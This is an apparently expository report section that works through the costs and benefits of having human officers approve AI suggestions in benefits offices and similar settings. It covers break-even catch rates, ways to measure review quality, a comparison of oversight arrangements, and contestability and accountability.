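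Nobody measured these costs in working offices. By the study's own account, oversight doesn't fit its standard tables, because it was unclear what kind of oversight would count as meaningful or whether systems would need a redesign. At the study's hourly rate of €32, €6,400 pays for 200 hours, enough for an officer to read 3,000 files at four minutes each. An office with 10,000 files would need 667 hours, so the official figure is realistic only for systems that make few decisions or for people who monitor a system without reading every case.

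Neither document lists delay as a cost, but it follows from simple arithmetic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose 200 files arrive each day, each needs four minutes, and two officers have six hours each for reviewing. They can finish 180 files a day, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 400 files, which is more than two days' work.

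Officers can also keep up by reading less. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### The value of one approval

The first section weighed the errors that approvers catch against the right suggestions they reject. To put this in money, let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong suggestion and *M* the loss from rejecting a right one. After the costs of review, the value of approval per case, compared with carrying out every suggestion unread, is:

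*e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *M* − *t* × *w* − *F* / *N*

Here *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *r* is the false rejection rate (written *f* in the first section). The reviewer spends time *t* at an hourly cost of *w*. *F* is the yearly fixed cost of training, records and audit, and *N* is the number of cases a year.

Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong, approvers reject 1% of the right ones, and either mistake costs €500. Four minutes of reading at €30 an hour costs €2 per case, and fixed costs of €20,000 spread over 10,000 cases add another €2. If approvers catch a share *c* of the wrong suggestions, they save an average of 0.05 × €500 × *c* = €25*c* per case. Wrong rejections cost 0.95 × 0.01 × €500 = €4.75 per case. The net value of approval is therefore €25*c* − €8.75 per case, so it breaks even when approvers catch 35% of the wrong suggestions.

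| Assumptions | Value per case |
|---|---|
| Catch rate of 60% | +€6.25 |
| Catch rate of 13.6% | −€5.35 |
| Catch rate of 13.6%, with 20 seconds of reading and 0.1% of right suggestions rejected | +€0.76 |
| Catch rate of 60%, with 1% of suggestions wrong | −€5.95 |
| Catch rate of 60%, with 1% wrong and €5,000 lost for each wrong acceptance | +€21.05 |

These figures are illustrative, and an office would have to replace all of them with its own. The 13.6% is the share of Anthropic's paid testers who refused a dangerous command. Careless reviewers read quickly and reject little, so the third row counts less than four minutes of reading. Approval then roughly pays for itself, but 86% of the errors get through. That might satisfy a manager who looks only at cost, but it would be misleading to call it a safeguard.

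The last two rows show what happens as models improve. With a catch rate of 60%, approval is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 3% of suggestions are wrong, unless a mistake would cause a large enough loss. An organisation with a very accurate system may therefore want people to approve only high-stakes decisions, such as surgery or stopping rent payments.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. It uses the share of decisions still wrong after review instead of separate rates for catches and wrong rejections. Review pays if the chance that a suggestion is right is below 1 minus that share, minus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. In the example, the share is 2.95%, so the limit is 1 − 0.0295 − 4/500, or 96.25%. Only 95% of suggestions are right, so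 review pays. This version needs just one measurement of the approvers, but it doesn't show whether they missed the remaining errors or introduced them. The share also changes when the software does, so an old figure may not hold for a new model.

*L* and *M* are the hardest numbers to agree on because the losses fall on different people. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024), an account of a German research project on credit and content moderation, asks whether a "good" lending decision means good for the applicant, the bank or society. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a home. If the bank counts only its own losses, *M* will be too small, and the bank will value approvers who reject too much.

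### Measuring catches and wrong rejections

An office needs to know *c* and *r* to use the formula, but ordinary records contain neither. There are three ways to estimate them, each with a different weakness.

The quickest way to estimate the catch rate is to seed the queue with wrong suggestions, the harmless test cases mentioned earlier as a remedy for fatigue. If approvers catch 7 of 20, the estimate is 35%, give or take 21 percentage points, a range that could mean a large gain or a large loss in the example. If they catch 35 of 100, the margin shrinks to about nine points. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. A file with the claimant's name misspelled doesn't test whether approvers can recognise a repaid loan. Approvers who notice the test files may also read more carefully for a while.

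Estimating *r* requires a test that includes correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and it takes many more files because wrong rejections are rare. Suppose approvers reject 5 of 500 suggestions that the office knows to be right. The estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Over that range, the value of approval at a catch rate of 60% falls from more than €9 a case to nothing.

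In a blind second review, a second officer decides a real case without seeing the suggestion or the first officer's decision, since either could act as an anchor. Rejections are few enough to review in full, while acceptances can be randomly sampled. In the example, 10,000 files would produce 395 rejections, made up of 300 catches and 95 mistakes. A sample of 500 from the 9,605 acceptances would contain about ten missed errors, which suggests about 192 among all the acceptances. The estimated catch rate is 300 / (300 + 192), or 61%. Because this estimate relies on about ten errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 77%.

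The second officer also makes mistakes. If they object to 5% of the 490 sound acceptances in the sample, they will report about 25 errors that don't exist alongside the ten real ones, and the catch rate will look much lower than it is. Someone has to settle the disagreements, ideally with more evidence than either officer had.

An outcome audit compares decisions with what happened afterwards. A hospital learns which patients developed cancer, and a lender learns which borrowers repaid. Outcomes are the most convincing evidence where they exist, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from observing them. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. The benefits office could avoid this problem by picking files at random, whatever the officer decided, and investigating them fully. It would need to do so fairly soon, because after two years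 the model will have changed and the staff may have too.

### Misleading approval rates and reading times

Suppose two officers each approve 960 of 1,000 suggestions, and 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. The first officer's 40 rejections include 30 of the errors. The second rejects 40 at random, which would catch about two errors and block about 38 correct suggestions. With the losses and costs assumed above, the first officer's work is worth about €6 a file and the second's loses about €22 a file, though their approval rates are identical.

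A high approval rate can also mislead. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff in Catalonia agree with RisCanvi, a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. These figures may reflect automation bias on a huge scale, but they can't be combined to calculate how often staff catch the program's errors, because the first covers all its assessments and the second only those that predict reoffending.

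*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing how often people override a machine with how often the machine is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That inference holds over thousands of decisions but not over a few. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer has a 90% chance of finding nothing to reject in the first 100.

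A very short reading time can show that a file wasn't really reviewed, as with the clerk who spent five seconds on each one. A long reading time doesn't confirm a real review, because a file can stay open during a phone call. Even genuine reading may achieve nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts by another AI and corrected nothing. Drafting with this review cost 2.2 times as much as drafting without it and took 3.2 times as long.

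The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that 84% of UK organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs, and 67% say they check them significantly. Neither figure measures how many errors these checks find.

### More approvals, better approvals or fewer

An office with money to spend on oversight could hire a second approver, help the first one do better, send people fewer cases, or buy an automated check. The table applies the earlier assumptions to 10,000 cases, 500 of which have wrong suggestions, and compares each choice with approving every suggestion without reading it.

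| Arrangement | Errors caught | Right suggestions rejected | Cost of running it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver reads everything | 300 | 95 | €40,000 | €62,500 |
| A second approver reads what the first accepted | 420 | 189 | €59,210 | €56,265 |
| One approver with six minutes and a better screen | 375 | 95 | €50,000 | €90,000 |
| One approver reads the riskiest fifth | 180 | 17 | €24,000 | €57,500 |
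| An automated check and no approver | 250 | 38 | €20,500 | €85,500 |

The second approver catches 120 more errors but makes the overall result worse. Only about 2% of the suggestions that reach this person are wrong, so the extra reading and the 94 additional wrong rejections outweigh the benefit of the errors caught. The true result could be even worse, because the calculation assumes that the two approvers' mistakes are independent.

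The third row covers the case where more time and a better screen raise the catch rate by 15 points, to 75%, without increasing false rejections. That improvement is worth €3.75 a case. But each extra percentage point of false rejections costs €4.75, so a screen that made approvers slightly more suspicious of everything would cancel the gain. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest screen raised both rates.

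If the risk score puts 60% of the errors in the riskiest fifth of cases, reading only that fifth keeps 92% of the value. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if an organisation reviews the cases with the largest expected savings first, each further case adds less. The paper also shows that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases they review. In its test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time, a demanding standard for the cases that are hardest for a model.

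The automated check in the last row catches half the errors, blocks 0.4% of right suggestions and costs five cents a case, plus the same fixed costs. It does well here because it is cheap and seldom blocks a right suggestion. Adding a person to review what it blocks could undo much of the benefit. Of the 288 blocked suggestions, 250 are wrong. An approver who still caught only 60% of wrong suggestions would release 100 of them, a loss of €50,000, to rescue 38 right ones worth €19,000. People probably do better when most of what they see is wrong, but an office should test this before it lets staff overrule the check.

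People and software may also catch different things. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore counts fraud that automated blocking stops but reviewers would have missed as a gain, and fraud that it lets through but reviewers would have caught as a loss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food benefits in the United States, where staff can review the error-prone parts of a case, check flags raised by an AI, or do both. It finds an advantage in doing both. When ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, relying on them alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much as the combination. The simulation assumes that staff correct just as many errors whether they spend 2.5 minutes on a flag or ten, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to the patent examiners.

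Random sampling is missing from the table because it stops few errors. It is mainly useful as evidence that an office can safely review less. *Counting the Bandages* uses the arithmetic behind the earlier sample sizes to set a rule for when an office can skip review. The office first needs about 3 / *q* correct cases in a row, where *q* is the error rate below which review isn't worthwhile. A system with that error rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time. In the example, *q* is about 3%, so the office would need to audit roughly 100 cases with no errors, or about 160 with one error. The rule works only for cases like the ones in the audit, and the office has to repeat the audit when the model changes.

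### Reasons for approval other than accuracy

The formula leaves out, among other things people want from a human decision, contestability, which is the chance to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. HIIG notes that opaque systems make this difficult, because people can't prove that a decision was unlawful if they don't know how the software reached it. An approver who clicked "accept" after five seconds knows little more than the claimant, and is less able to explain the decision or consider an objection than an official who has studied the file.

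A decision can be contestable even if nobody approved it in advance. UK law, as amended by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lets people challenge a fully automated decision and obtain human intervention afterwards. If 300 of 10,000 claimants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the officers' time would cost €4,500, compared with €20,000 for reading every file. The appeals would also bring in information the software never had. But a claimant whose rent money is stopped in error goes without it until the appeal succeeds, and those who most need help may be the least able to appeal. Approval beforehand is therefore easiest to justify where the harm is immediate and the people affected are unlikely to complain.

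Approval also makes a named person responsible, so a claimant knows whom to ask and someone in the office has a reason to object when the same mistake keeps recurring. This works only if the approver could have changed the result. HIIG recalls the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the conviction of more than 900 people. Prosecutors and courts handled those cases, so many people were formally responsible. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities combined an AI system with human oversight and still wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay money. An organisation could instead make the manager who sets the workload and the filter answerable for the results, since that person decides how much an approver can notice.

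Approval may also make decisions seem more legitimate to the people they affect. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Even the technically minded students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment wanted people to stay involved. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30% answered 100.

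The students' adjustments had made their predictions less accurate, and Sele and Chugunova can't tell whether the students didn't realise this or thought human control was worth the loss of accuracy. An office can at least calculate what its approval step costs. In the example, with a catch rate of 13.6% and four minutes of reading per file, approval costs €53,500 a year more than it saves. Claimants might well consider that a fair price for having a person look at their case. They might think otherwise if they knew that the person misses 86 of every 100 errors, so an office that relies on public trust in its approvers ought to publish their catch rate.
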